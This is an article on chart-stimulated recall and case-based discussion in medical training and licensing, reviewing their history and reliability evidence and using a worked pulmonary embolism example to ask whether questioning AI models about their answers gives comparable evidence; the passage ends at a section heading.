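# Questioning AI systems about their own decisions: chart-stimulated recall and case-based discussion as models

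## How examiners question clinicians about their own cases

Chart-stimulated recall is an oral assessment of how a doctor reasons. An examiner reads the record (the chart) of a patient the doctor has treated, then asks the doctor to explain each decision. Case-based discussion is the British version, a structured conversation between a doctor and an assessor about a case the doctor managed. Regulators, specialty boards and training programmes use these interviews to learn how the doctor reached those decisions, because a chart mostly records what the doctor did.

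Anyone can now ask an AI system the same questions about an answer it has just given and get a fluent reply. It is harder to say whether that reply is comparable evidence, because a model's explanation often doesn't match what produced its answer. The comparison depends on practical details of the human interview, such as who chooses the case and what information the doctor has when answering.

### Choosing the case and preparing

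Programs differ in who chooses the record. In *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment*, a short guide for people who train American residents (doctors in specialty training), Philibert (2018) notes that faculty usually select it, though the learner sometimes does. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, has the assessor alone choose. Under its *Chart Stimulated Recall Package* (2021), the assessor reviews 30 charts and then picks 10 to discuss, preferably ones that raised concerns.

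British training gives the doctor more control. The guidance sheet *Case-based discussion (CBD)* covers the foundation programme, the first two years of work after medical school. The doctor brings two records of recent patients, each containing an entry the doctor wrote, and the trainer picks one. In general practice, the trainee chooses both the case and the aspects to discuss. Rauf (2021), in *Case-Based Discussion in United Kingdom General Practice Training*, observes that trainees usually bring cases they handled well. The general practice trainer may well be hearing about a success, unlike the Alberta assessor, who looks for problems.

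Brown, Holsgrove and Teeluckdharry (2011) give the fullest account of the preparation in *Case-based discussion*, a guide for British psychiatrists. The assessor receives the notes a few days ahead, reads them, and writes out around three questions, preferably each on a different objective in the training curriculum. They admit that this may seem "somewhat obsessional", but argue that an unprepared assessor ends up either discussing the patient's problems or quizzing the doctor on facts.

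The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2020), which accredits American residency programmes, recommends still more structure, with a checklist of questions and assessors who have learned the purpose of each question and what a good answer contains. It also says the doctor should know the criteria beforehand.

Brown and colleagues also give the doctor time to reread the record before the discussion starts, and the record stays available throughout, so the doctor never answers from memory alone. Part of any answer may come from remembering the decision, and part from rereading the notes and working out what must have happened.

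### The questions

Most of the questions are about why the clinician made a decision and what else they considered. CPSA, the Alberta regulator, says in *Chart Stimulated Recall* (2021) that the questions are meant to gain information that is not readily apparent in the chart. UBC CPD's *Chart Stimulated Recall (CSR) Report* (2020), a form for assessors in British Columbia, begins with a prompt to describe the visit. It then lists the question "What specific features led you to this diagnosis or clinical impression?", followed by one about other conditions.

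Brown and colleagues offer a broader bank of questions. Examiners can ask what information the doctor had and why it was relevant, what the options were, and what disadvantages the chosen option has. They can also ask what evidence or guideline supports that choice and how the doctor would engage someone who disagreed. Other prompts cover the patient's point of view, the law, and which colleagues the doctor involved.

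Brown and colleagues deliberately leave the obvious what-if question out of that bank. It asks what the doctor would have done if a named fact of the case had been different. They warn that trainers may at first struggle to resist asking it. They think trainers should resist, because the discussion assesses what the doctor did with this patient, and hypotheticals turn it into a viva (the British name for an oral examination of knowledge). Trainers can still ask, "What is your next step?"

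The ban is based on George Miller's 1990 pyramid, a ranking that medical educators use widely. From bottom to top, its levels are knowing, knowing how, showing how and doing. Brown and colleagues want case-based discussion to stay near the top, and a doctor who speculates about an imaginary patient is being assessed a level or two lower.

That is a reasonable position, but an examiner who keeps to the rule cannot easily find out whether a clinician's decision depended on the reason given. The examiner can still judge whether the reason is a good one.

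### Scores, feedback and time

There is no standard way to score the answers. *A Case for Caution* (Reddy, Endo and colleagues, 2015) describes forms that range from checklists with comment boxes to rating scales, and *Chart Stimulated Recall* (Lang, 2019) adds that some users give no score at all. Examiners also differ in what they score. An examiner using Emory University's tool for interviews about treatment plans circles the kinds of thinking that appear in each reply and deliberately ignores whether the treatment was right. A British general practice trainer grades the trainee against the standard of a doctor ready to practise independently, even in the first months of training. Rauf reports that trainees find this hard to accept.

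In British Columbia, the candidate must co-sign the form recording the interview and can note disagreement on it. UBC CPD also advises assessors who disagree with a candidate to present their view as their own and not as the correct one.

Feedback usually follows at once, face to face. Philibert caps it at three strengths and three areas for improvement per session, and the ACGME wants the conversation to cover what the learner will do differently. The time involved varies more than one might expect for what is nominally one method:

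| Setting | Time | What the examiner records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alberta regulator (CPSA) | About 2 hours for 10 charts | A summary of each visit and any concerns that remain after the discussion |
| US residency (Philibert) | 15–20 minutes per session | A worksheet with strengths and areas for improvement |
| US residency (ACGME) | 30–60 minutes | Comments on the learner's response to set questions |
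| UK psychiatry (Brown and colleagues) | 25–30 minutes, about 10 of them for feedback | A judgement against curriculum objectives |
| UK foundation programme (*Case-based discussion (CBD)*) | 20 minutes, including the form | Free-text feedback and an agreed action, with no grade |
| UK general practice (Rauf) | About an hour, including the electronic paperwork | A grade for competence |

The Alberta allowance works out at roughly 12 minutes a chart, enough for a handful of questions. Lang's estimate of 25–35 minutes per encounter is probably more realistic for a single case, since it includes the time the examiner spends reading the chart.

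### From American board examinations to British training

Chart-stimulated recall began in American emergency medicine. Rauf credits J. L. Maatsch with developing it for the American Board of Emergency Medicine, which certifies specialists in that field. Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley (2017), in *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*, date its use to the early 1980s and give its original purpose as recertification, the periodic re-examination of practicing specialists. The board's bibliography includes a 1984 article by R. R. Huang that still presents the method as new.

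According to the ACGME, the board had shown by 1982 that a well-designed version of the method could support certification decisions. The board's examiners were trained specifically to question candidates and score their replies, and the ACGME doubts that ordinary training programmes can easily match that. Reddy and colleagues report that the method was later dropped from much certification work because it was expensive, took time and needed experienced assessors. *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination* (Gottlieb, Holzman and colleagues, 2026) describes the board's new examination for 2026, which uses in-person stations with set communication cases and procedures.

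In Canada, the method became a way to check on practising doctors. Norman and colleagues reported in 1993 on assessing the competency of primary care physicians in a peer review programme, in which doctors examine other doctors' work. The Alberta and British Columbia forms belong to the same regulatory tradition.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, adapted the North American work for its own assessments of doctors' performance. Training bodies followed, including the Royal College of Psychiatrists, which has used case-based discussion since 2007. The National School of Healthcare Science's *The purpose of case-based discussions* describes the method's spread to other healthcare professions.

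The foundation programme originally used case-based discussion as a graded test. Assessors marked each discussion on a six-point scale, and supervisors considered the marks when deciding whether a new doctor could progress to full registration. The 2012 curriculum dropped the scale and renamed the discussions "supervised learning events". The General Medical Council had concluded that such assessments were not reliable enough to certify competence on their own. A foundation doctor now completes at least two case-based discussions in each four-month placement, and the written feedback is only for that doctor's benefit.

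Other programmes still use the discussions as assessments. General practice trainers grade them, and trainee healthcare scientists must pass a set number to complete a module. "Case-based discussion" therefore means a test in one British programme and an unmarked teaching conversation in another. A doctor has more reason to make a decision sound tidy when the discussion is graded.

### How the interview differs from its neighbours

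In chart review, the cheapest alternative, an assessor reads the records without speaking to the doctor. This works for checking documentation and can show whether the doctor ordered a test that a guideline recommends. But clinical notes are often short or incomplete. Sinnott and colleagues reviewed eight primary care studies in which interviewers used charts to prompt doctors' recall. The interviews revealed reasons for not acting, social and clinical influences that nobody had written down, and gaps between what doctors did and what they believed they did. For example, when a doctor omits a test, the chart contains nothing about it, and only the doctor can say whether the omission was a choice or an oversight.

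Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describes thinking aloud as putting one's reasoning into words while working through a case, with or without prompts from an examiner. The doctor starts talking before reaching a decision. In chart-stimulated recall, the examiner asks about the reasoning afterwards, using the chart as a prompt. By then the doctor knows the decision and quite possibly how the patient fared. Sinnott and colleagues list faulty recall among the pitfalls of chart-stimulated recall.

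In an oral examination on invented cases, the examiner can present every candidate with the same patient, on paper or through a trained actor, and can change the facts at will. But candidates describe what they would do, or what they think an examiner would like to hear. Questions based on a doctor's own chart are about a real case, but the answers are harder to compare because no two doctors bring the same patient.

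The boundary is not sharp. Sinnott and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Jennett and colleagues in which 20 Calgary family physicians agreed to see an actor posing as a patient, without knowing who it would be or what the complaint was. Each doctor ran a normal consultation and wrote a normal chart, which a nurse then used as the prompt for a 20-minute interview. The doctors made real decisions about an invented patient, and all of them faced the same case.

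### An invented example: the clot in the lung

In an invented case, a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, twelve days after a hip operation, with a pulse of 112. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. Two tests are available. The D-dimer blood test measures a fragment that clots release as they break down, and a normal result is enough to rule out a clot in a patient at fairly low risk. A CT scan with injected dye can show the clot itself, but it exposes the patient to radiation and to the dye. The chart shows that the doctor skipped the D-dimer and ordered the scan, but not why.

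The examiner asks why. The doctor's stated reason, meaning what a person or model says led to a decision, is a Wells score of 6. The Wells score is a points system for estimating how likely a clot is. This patient gets 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery, and 3 because the doctor judged a clot to be the likeliest diagnosis. She has none of the other features that earn points. In the common two-level version of the rule, a score above 4 sends the patient straight to the scan, and a score of 4 or less means that the D-dimer comes first:

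- As it happened: 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6, so the scan comes first.
- Without the fast pulse and the surgery: 3, so the D-dimer comes first.

This is a good answer by the standards of an ordinary case-based discussion, because it is specific, it follows an accepted rule and its arithmetic is right. But a doctor who had ordered the scan out of habit, or because of a clot missed the month before, could have added up the same points from the chart afterwards and given the same answer.

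So the examiner breaks the British rule and asks a what-if question: what would the doctor have done if the pulse had been normal and there had been no operation? If the score really determined the decision, the doctor should say they would have ordered a D-dimer first. A doctor who says "I would have scanned her anyway" casts doubt on the stated reason. The fast pulse and the surgery would then not be driving factors, which are features of the case that change the decision when they are changed.

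Such a question needs careful wording. If the examiner removes only the fast pulse or only the surgery, the score is 4.5, still above the cut-off. A doctor who follows the rule faithfully would scan in either case, so an examiner who removed one fact at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The examiner should also say whether the doctor's judgement that a clot is the most likely diagnosis is supposed to stay fixed. That judgement contributes 3 points, half the total, and it rests partly on the fast pulse and the recent operation. Without them, the doctor might no longer rank a clot first, and the score would fall to 0, though the plan would still begin with the D-dimer.

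### What a language model writes, and when

Now suppose somebody gives the same patient's details to an AI system and asks which test to order. The system is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It takes in the case and the question, calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and selects one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each step involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, none of which appears in the answer.

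Many models write out some working before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the woman with the suspected clot, it might list her risk factors and add up the Wells score. Because each new token depends on the text before it, what the model writes in the trace can affect its answer.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after it was made. If a model recommends a CT scan and the user then asks why it skipped the D-dimer, the model generates its reply token by token, as before, but the text it is continuing now includes its own answer. That reply cannot have influenced the choice of test. Neither kind of text is sure to match what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation does match it.

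A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing, because the model writes it while working toward an answer. A post-hoc explanation comes later, as in chart-stimulated recall, with the model's earlier answer serving as the chart. The Wells score of 6 could appear in either. If it is in the trace, the model wrote it before recommending the scan, and it may have contributed to that recommendation. If it appears only in the reply to the examiner, the model wrote it when it could already see that it had recommended the scan.

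## How well these interviews measure a clinician's competence

Anyone who questions an AI system the way an examiner questions a clinician is using a method from medicine, and probably hopes to gain some of its credibility too. How much credibility the method deserves depends on how well the interviews measure a clinician's competence. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, though less thoroughly than the method's popularity would suggest.

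### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different cases and examiners. Researchers express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 0.39, for example, means that real differences between examinees account for 39% of the variation in their scores. The rest is error from sources such as an easy patient or a harsh examiner.

That figure comes from a real examination. *Assessing psychiatric competencies* (2008), a review of workplace assessments for psychiatrists, reports a 1970s study by the American Board of Internal Medicine of the "long case", in which a trainee examines a real patient unobserved and then answers an examiner's questions. One long case gave a reliability of 0.24, and two gave 0.39. The standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts this improvement. If a single case has reliability r, then

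reliability of n cases = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a single-case reliability of r = 0.24 and n = 2 cases, the reliability of the average is 0.48 / 1.24, or 0.39. Averaging over cases helps because random errors partly cancel, but each extra case helps less than the one before. By the same formula, it would take 13 long cases to reach 0.8, a common target when a decision has serious consequences.

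Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, examiners could agree on every candidate because they were all marking how confident the candidate sounded. *AMEE Guide No. 57*, an overview of assessment theory from the Association for Medical Education in Europe, describes validity as a chain of arguments from observed behaviour to a score, and from the score to a claim about the person.

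### From one interview to a decision about the doctor

For an interview about a patient's chart, that train of arguments is fairly long. Suppose the examiner in the invented case of the suspected clot likes the doctor's explanation about the Wells score and gives it 5 out of 6. Getting from there to a decision about the doctor takes four inferences:

1. From the answers to a score. The examiner has to turn a conversation into a number, and a colleague who heard the same conversation should arrive at roughly the same number.
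2. From that score to other cases. A 5 for this patient should predict how the doctor would score on other charts, such as those of a feverish child or a man with chest pain. Williamson and Osborne (2012), in *Critical Analysis of Case Based Discussions*, warn that performance in one assessment can be a poor predictor of performance in another context.
3. From other cases to everyday practice. A doctor who could explain twenty charts well might still work differently at four in the morning. Reddy and colleagues value the interview's distance from the time pressure of clinical care, because it leaves room for reflection. The same distance makes the interview less like the work.
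4. From practice to a decision. Somebody has to say what standard is good enough and what happens to a doctor who falls short. For surgical trainees in Britain, ISCP's *Guidance for using the Case-Based Discussion (CBD)* (2015) gives the primary purpose of the discussion as structured teaching and feedback. A programme that wants to hold a trainee back on the strength of the same conversation needs further evidence.

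Evidence for one inference from an interview score doesn't support the others. For example, two examiners can both give a doctor a 5 on one chart even if the doctor would have scored 2 on the next.

### The emergency medicine studies

The oldest evidence comes from the American Board of Emergency Medicine, where the method began. In 1984 Maatsch, Huang and colleagues reported that doctors' scores on chart-stimulated recall were related to their results on the board's examinations, which researchers call concurrent validity (agreement with another measure of the same ability). They also estimated that an examiner needs three to six cases to assess a doctor's competence in emergency medicine. In 1990 Solomon and colleagues compared the interview with a simulated patient encounter and, according to *Assessing psychiatric competencies*, found the interview reliable when examiners were adequately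 trained.

The American Board of Emergency Medicine's bibliography lists a field trial of several recertification methods in 1987 and a final report on its recertification research in 1988. But some of the evidence from this group concerns other kinds of examination. Lindenfeld's doctoral thesis, which Maatsch directed, found that multiple-choice scores correlated fairly highly with scores on simulated clinical encounters, and that both formats separated groups with different levels of competence. This suggests that examiners can rate clinical performance sensibly, but the thesis didn't test interviews about a doctor's own patients.

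Concurrent validity is also slightly awkward support for the interview. A doctor who knows a lot of medicine tends to do well on any medical examination, so some correlation is almost inevitable. The main argument for the interview is that it picks up reasoning other tests miss, so the more closely its scores correlate with theirs, the harder it is to see what it adds.

### Telling weak doctors from strong ones in Ontario

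Norman, Davis and colleagues (1993), in *Competency assessment of primary care physicians as part of a peer review program*, studied 83 doctors in three groups. They picked 26 at random from the Hamilton area as a reference group, 20 volunteered, and the licensing body referred the other 37 after a disciplinary hearing or a peer review. Chart-stimulated recall was one of five tests. The others were a structured oral examination, a multiple-choice paper, encounters with standardized patients (people trained to present the same complaint each time), and an objective structured clinical examination (a series of short practical stations).

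*Assessing psychiatric competencies* reports that reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across the tests and that every test distinguished between the groups. Chart-stimulated recall was among the three tests that did best.

This is probably the strongest single study in the method's favour, but its design makes a good result easier to get. Reliability coefficients rise when examinees differ widely, as they probably do in a sample that mixes ordinary doctors with doctors referred by a disciplinary body. Residents in the same year of one programme are more alike, so the same interview would probably give a lower coefficient for them.

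The difference in interview scores between doctors in trouble and the rest is also hard to interpret. It could reflect reasoning, but the multiple-choice test separated the groups too, so it could equally reflect medical knowledge.

The Ontario work also shows how much structure a regulator thought these assessments needed. *Defensible assessment of the competency of the practicing physician* (Cunnington, Hanna and colleagues, 1997) describes how McMaster University's assessment programme, which Ontario's regulator backed, changed after outside experts reviewed it in 1995. The programme dropped one of its four tests, an oral examination called the Structured Office Oral, because it had too little structure to be reliable and added little to the other tests. The programme kept chart-stimulated recall but rebuilt it with help from the American emergency medicine board, so that examiners would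 run and interpret it in a more standard way. Doctors' licences were at stake, and the programme expected legal challenges.

### What the interview adds to the chart in Quebec

Goulet, Jacques and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts*, asked the narrower question of whether talking to the doctor changes the rating. They randomly selected 25 family physicians from a pool of about 300 in Quebec, where the law requires the licensing authority to assess practising doctors whether or not they volunteer. For each physician, they randomly selected 25 to 40 charts. They compared ratings from the charts alone with ratings from the charts plus an interview.

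| What the reviewers rated | Agreement between chart alone and chart plus interview |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 81% |
| Chart keeping | 75% |
| Treatment plan | 74% |
| Clinical investigation | 69% |

For clinical investigation, which includes the choice of tests, the two methods disagreed nearly a third of the time. One would expect the interview to matter most in this area, since a chart rarely explains why a doctor didn't order a test. Goulet and colleagues conclude that chart review alone seems to miss important information about the quality of care.

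They may well be right, but reviewers who worked only from the charts did not agree especially well with one another. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.44 and 0.56. (If two reviewers would agree on 60% of charts by chance and actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5.) Lang calls this agreement moderate, for reviewers with six months of training. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in rating, which would have appeared without any interview.

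A rating that changes after the interview also isn't necessarily more accurate. The doctor might have supplied a true fact that the notes left out, or might only have given a convincing account. Either would change the rating, and the agreement figures would look the same in both cases.

### How many cases British trainees need

Davies and colleagues reported in 2009 on workplace assessments in Britain, including case-based discussion in the foundation programme. Their data suggested that four cases gave good reliability, though eight were preferable. Scores also rose between the first and second halves of the year, which they took as a sign of validity because new doctors ought to improve. That inference is reasonable, but trainees also get better at being interviewed, and supervisors may give higher marks later in the year because they expect improvement.

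Other British studies disagree about the number of cases. Brittlebank and colleagues (2013) needed four discussions to reach a reliability of 0.8 with psychiatry trainees. Johnson and colleagues (2011), in a pilot covering several training programmes, needed twelve to reach 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula puts these results on the same scale as the long case and the mini-CEX, in which an assessor watches a trainee with a patient for about 20 minutes:

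| Assessment | Cases | Reliability | Cases needed for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case-based discussion (Brittlebank and colleagues) | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Mini-CEX | 8 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Long case, two examiners | 2 | 0.39 | 13 |
| Case-based discussion (Johnson and colleagues) | 12 | 0.70 | 21 |

Case-based discussion has both the highest and the lowest reliability in this table, and the format itself seems unlikely to explain a gap between 4 cases and 21. Assessors in Johnson's pilot interpreted the scoring scale differently, which would lower reliability. High reliability can also be misleading, because if one supervisor conducts all of a trainee's discussions, consistent scores may partly reflect that supervisor's settled opinion of the trainee.

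Eardley and colleagues (2013) found no clear relation between surgical trainees' stage of training and their ratings. Williamson and Osborne, who were surgical trainees when they wrote, suggest this is because assessors mark each trainee against the standard for that trainee's stage, so a novice and a near-specialist can earn the same mark. This makes sense for teaching, but it removes one of the simplest checks on whether the score measures skill.

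*Utility of Case-Based Discussions as Workplace Based Assessments in Medical Training*, a scoping review, is the broadest recent survey of the research. Its authors found 4,375 papers, read 131 in full and kept 41 original studies and three systematic reviews. Only one of the original studies included medical students. Validity varied between studies and was highest in some that used rating scales with behavioural anchors, which are short descriptions of what a doctor at each point on the scale does. Protected time and engaged assessors also improved validity. There was some evidence that the discussions improve clinical reasoning, but too little research on cost to say whether they are worth the money.

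### What can distort a score

Reddy and colleagues, writing for people who run American residency programmes, list ways a chart-stimulated recall score can go wrong. The examiner may see too small or too unrepresentative a sample of the doctor's reasoning, or the score may partly reflect something other than reasoning.

The most basic problem is that the interviews cover too few cases. Williamson and Osborne note that surgical trainees need only six discussions a year, which can't represent the whole curriculum, especially if a trainee keeps bringing patients with the same condition.

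Letting the examinee choose the case makes this worse. A straightforward case may get a high rating because it involved few difficult decisions, while a trainee who brings a complicated case to get advice may get a low one. Bodgener and Tavabie (2011) and Mehta and colleagues (2013) found that some trainees chose hard cases for the challenge and others chose easy ones for a good mark. An examiner can't correct for this by marking everyone down a little, because trainees who use the discussion to learn already get lower marks for doing so.

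Follow-up questions also vary because they depend on what the doctor has just said, so two doctors with near-identical charts can end up taking quite different tests. Either side can also misunderstand an open question. Reddy and colleagues want researchers to develop standard prompts, which would make scores easier to compare. But a fixed script would reduce the examiner's freedom to pursue an odd answer, and that freedom is much of the reason for holding an interview.

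Scores can also depend on how long ago the doctor saw the patient. Sinnott and colleagues describe a study of prostate cancer screening in which the interviewers used charts from the previous two weeks. They still had to exclude several charts because the doctors could not remember whether they had discussed screening with the patient. Reddy and colleagues add that a resident who has just finished a night shift may do badly for that reason alone.

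If the chart doesn't make clear what happened, the examiner will spend the session establishing the facts and may end up grading the resident's record-keeping. Gaps in charts are common. In a study by Norman and colleagues (1985), patients visited family physicians, and the researchers compared each chart with the patient's report and with a list of things a doctor should do. The physicians left out 30% to 45% of the procedures and failed to record 50% to 70% of the listed items.

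Fluency affects the score too. A resident who is not a native English speaker may need longer to answer, and an examiner may mistake the pause for weak reasoning. An unfamiliar accent could have a similar effect. Aggressive questioning can make a candidate fidget, which also looks bad, and examiners may be biased about age, sex or race. In the 1993 Ontario study, doctors' final results were related to whether they had graduated in Canada or abroad. This may reflect real differences in competence, but an examination conducted partly by conversation can't easily rule out the effects of fluency or bias. Examiners would probably overrate a language model's reasoning, because the model answers fluently whether or not its reasoning is sound.

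Finally, examiners have their own views of the case. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a patient who is short of breath, where a cardiologist may steer the questions towards heart failure and a lung specialist towards emphysema. The woman in the invented case was also short of breath, and her doctor, who suspected a clot, could have struggled with either examiner. An examiner who uses their own approach as the standard will mark down a doctor who reasoned well but differently. An examiner whose knowledge is out of date may mark down a doctor who is right.

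### Why Reddy and colleagues reject it as the only test

Conducting more interviews would enlarge a small sample, but it takes staff time. Reddy and colleagues calculate that giving three 20-minute interviews to each of the 64 residents in an average-sized internal medicine programme would take 64 hours a year, not counting preparation or feedback.

An hour per resident covers only three cases. Lang's fuller estimate of 25 to 35 minutes per encounter raises the programme's total to between 80 and 112 hours. Eight cases per resident, the number Davies and colleagues preferred, would take roughly 210 to 300 hours. If Johnson's figures are typical, a reliability of 0.8 would require 21 cases per resident, or 560 to 784 hours in total.

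Averaging scores over more interviews reduces errors that differ from case to case, such as those caused by an unusually easy patient, but not errors that recur. A resident who loses marks for hesitant English will lose them in every interview, so the average score will be very reliable but will still understate the resident's clinical competence.

This is why Reddy and colleagues say that chart-stimulated recall should not be the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, such as whether a resident may progress. They still recommend it as one of several sources of evidence for the committees that judge residents' progress, because they think it captures something about decision-making that other assessments may miss. They also want programmes to train examiners to run the interview and choose what to ask about.

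### Why other reviews call it valid and reliable

Several reviews are much more positive. Sinnott and colleagues describe the method's validity and reliability in assessment as "proven". *Assessing psychiatric competencies* calls both reasonable. Williamson and Osborne conclude that case-based discussions are valid and reliable if assessors use them appropriately.

These verdicts rest on little evidence, much of it shared. Sinnott and colleagues rely on the 1993 Ontario study and the 1997 account of the redesigned programme. Their own review covered research interviews and excluded studies of competence assessment, so it did not test the verdict they repeat. *Assessing psychiatric competencies* relies on the Ontario study and the two from emergency medicine, and says in the same passage that research on the method is extremely scarce. Williamson and Osborne reach their conclusion after listing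 serious doubts, including that assessors without formal training score more generously than trained ones.

Their condition, "if used appropriately", is therefore important. In *Case-based discussion: perceptions of feedback*, a survey of 78 trainees at one British hospital, only 19% of the discussions had been planned in advance. The favourable results from Ontario and the emergency medicine board came from carefully designed tests, so they provide little evidence that an unplanned chat with a busy supervisor measures competence well.

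Much of Reddy and colleagues' case rests on research into oral examinations in general, and they don't measure how far each problem distorts chart-stimulated recall scores, so some of the threats may turn out to be small. But anyone who wants to rely on the scores for high-stakes decisions has the burden of proof, and Lang still lists the number of encounters needed for such decisions as unknown. The Ontario study doesn't really contradict this caution, because Norman and colleagues concluded that an examination with several components was reliable and valid as a whole, and chart-stimulated recall was only one of those components.

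None of these studies checked whether the doctors' accounts of their reasoning were true. The researchers compared interview scores with other examination scores, with the doctors' disciplinary history, or with ratings of the chart. These comparisons can't show why a doctor made a decision. Jennett and Affleck pointed out in 1998 that the method relies on self-report, so a doctor may misremember a decision or rationalize it afterwards. Well-trained examiners could all give the Wells score explanation a 5, even if the doctor in the invented case had ordered the scan out of habit.

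## What a stated reason is evidence of, and how well clinicians know their own reasons

If the doctor in the invented case did order the scan out of habit, the explanation about the Wells score is a false account of the decision, but it still gives a sound reason for the scan. How much the falsehood matters depends on what the examiner wanted to learn, and people ask "why did you do that?" for at least three purposes.

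### Three things the answer can show

The answer can show how the doctor reached the decision. Somebody investigating a missed clot wants to know what the doctor noticed, which other diagnoses they considered and what led them to their conclusion. The answer is useful for that purpose only if it is true.

A stated reason can show that the doctor knows a good justification. That may be enough for a teacher, because a doctor who can explain when to skip the D-dimer has learned something useful, whether or not they thought of it in the emergency department.

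A stated reason can also show what the doctor would do with a similar patient. This probably matters most to a licensing body, which must decide whether the doctor may keep treating people. A doctor who says that a score above 4 calls for a scan has stated a rule, and the licensing body wants to know whether the doctor will follow it with future patients.

A competent, truthful doctor usually provides all three at once, so examiners seldom need to separate them. But a doctor doesn't have to be very unusual to provide some without the others.

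An expert who has seen several hundred clots might recognise another by looking at the woman from the end of the bed, go straight to the scan, and later tell the examiner that the reason was the Wells score of 6. The expert never added up the score, so this answer is wrong about how the decision came about, though the expert plainly knows the justification. It is less clear whether the answer predicts the expert's next decision. If experts recognise clots by roughly the features that the score counts, their judgement and the score will agree about most patients. They may well disagree near the cut-off, where a patient who scores 4 looks much like one who scores 4.5.

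A trainee might order the scan because a senior colleague always does, pick that patient for a case-based discussion, and read the guideline the night before the discussion. The trainee then gives the same answer as the expert, word for word. The answer is a sound justification for the scan, but it isn't why the trainee ordered it. An assessor grading last month's work should not rely on it, because it is little evidence of how the trainee handled patients then. A teacher should still be pleased, since it may be strong evidence of how the trainee will handle patients next month, if the trainee remembers the guideline.

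Finally, a doctor might say, "I missed a clot last month, so now I scan everyone who is short of breath." This doctor chose the right test for a bad reason, because scanning everyone would needlessly expose many low-risk patients to radiation and dye. The answer would get the lowest mark of the three, but it is probably the most useful to anyone worried about patients, because it is true and predicts the doctor's future conduct very well.

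### An argument against comparing models with clinicians

The obvious argument against treating a model's answers as comparable evidence goes like this:

1. An interview with a clinician counts as evidence about reasoning because the clinician's account tells how the clinician reached the decision.
2. A language model's account often does not tell how the model reached its answer.
3. An account that does not tell how a decision came about is no evidence about reasoning.

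So questioning a model does not give comparable evidence.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Researchers have tested the claim about models directly, including on medical questions. Psychologists have been testing claims like the one about clinicians since at least the 1970s, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### What British general practitioners said and what they did

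The most useful study for this purpose is *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, by Evans, Harries and colleagues in Plymouth (1995). In it, 35 general practitioners each saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, one per computer screen. Each screen gave 13 pieces of information, or cues. Some were medical, such as cholesterol level, diabetes and a family history of heart disease. Others were the patient's occupation, personality and attitude to treatment. The doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug.

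Evans and colleagues generated the cue values at random, so that the cues barely correlated with one another and the influence of each would be easy to separate. They then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a formula best reproduces a set of ratings. They fitted a formula of this form to each doctor's ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × cholesterol + b₂ × hypertension + … + b₁₃ × personality

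They put the weights on a common scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the cue made no difference and a negative weight means it made the doctor less likely to prescribe. A cue with a clearly non-zero weight is a driving factor for that doctor.

As soon as a doctor had finished, an interviewer went through the cues and asked how much each had mattered, from 0 to 10. The interviewer added a minus sign if the doctor said that the cue counted against prescribing. In the end 33 doctors supplied usable ratings and 34 gave stated weights. Some of the results:

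| Cue | Median stated weight | Mean regression weight | Doctors it significantly influenced (of 33) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cholesterol level | 9.0 | 0.38 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 7.0 | 0.15 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7.0 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Hypertension | 6.0 | 0.06 | 8 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6.0 | 0.09 | 6 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 6.0 | 0.17 | 16 |
| Smoking | −3.5 | −0.09 | 14 |
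| Occupation | 0 | 0.03 | 3 |

The doctors were right about how cholesterol influenced their prescribing but strikingly wrong about family history. Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that family history made them more likely to prescribe, but it significantly influenced only 7 of 33. Diabetes had the same median stated weight, 7, and influenced three times as many doctors, so a stated weight of 7 is very weak evidence of whether a cue influenced a doctor's decisions.

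A factor with a non-significant weight may still have had a weak influence that 130 cases were too few to detect. But the doctors had rated family history and cholesterol almost equally important, and family history's average weight was about a sixth of cholesterol's. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that these risk factors matter but could not weigh so many at once. Most of the doctors said they had no written protocol for these decisions or didn't follow the one they had.

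Evans and colleagues also found that doctors' denials were more trustworthy than their claims. If a doctor said that a cue had made no difference, it probably hadn't, but when a doctor claimed to have used a cue, the regression did not reliably show an effect. Part of this difference arises because so few cues had an effect. The published counts give an average of about ten cues claimed per doctor and only about four with a significant effect. At that rate, a doctor who answered at random would be right in about two thirds of denials and one third of claims.

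The finding is still awkward for chart-stimulated recall, because its questions mostly invite claims about what led to a decision.

The interviews did produce reasons, which the regression could not. Eleven doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe for smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some doctors said the drug would be wasted because smoking was so much more dangerous. Others wanted to withhold it until the patient stopped, and a common attitude was that there is little point in helping people who won't help themselves. All of these reasons produce the same negative weight in the regression, and only the doctor can say which applies. Nobody could check those answers either, though they are unflattering enough to seem believable.

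### Whether imaginary patients are a fair test

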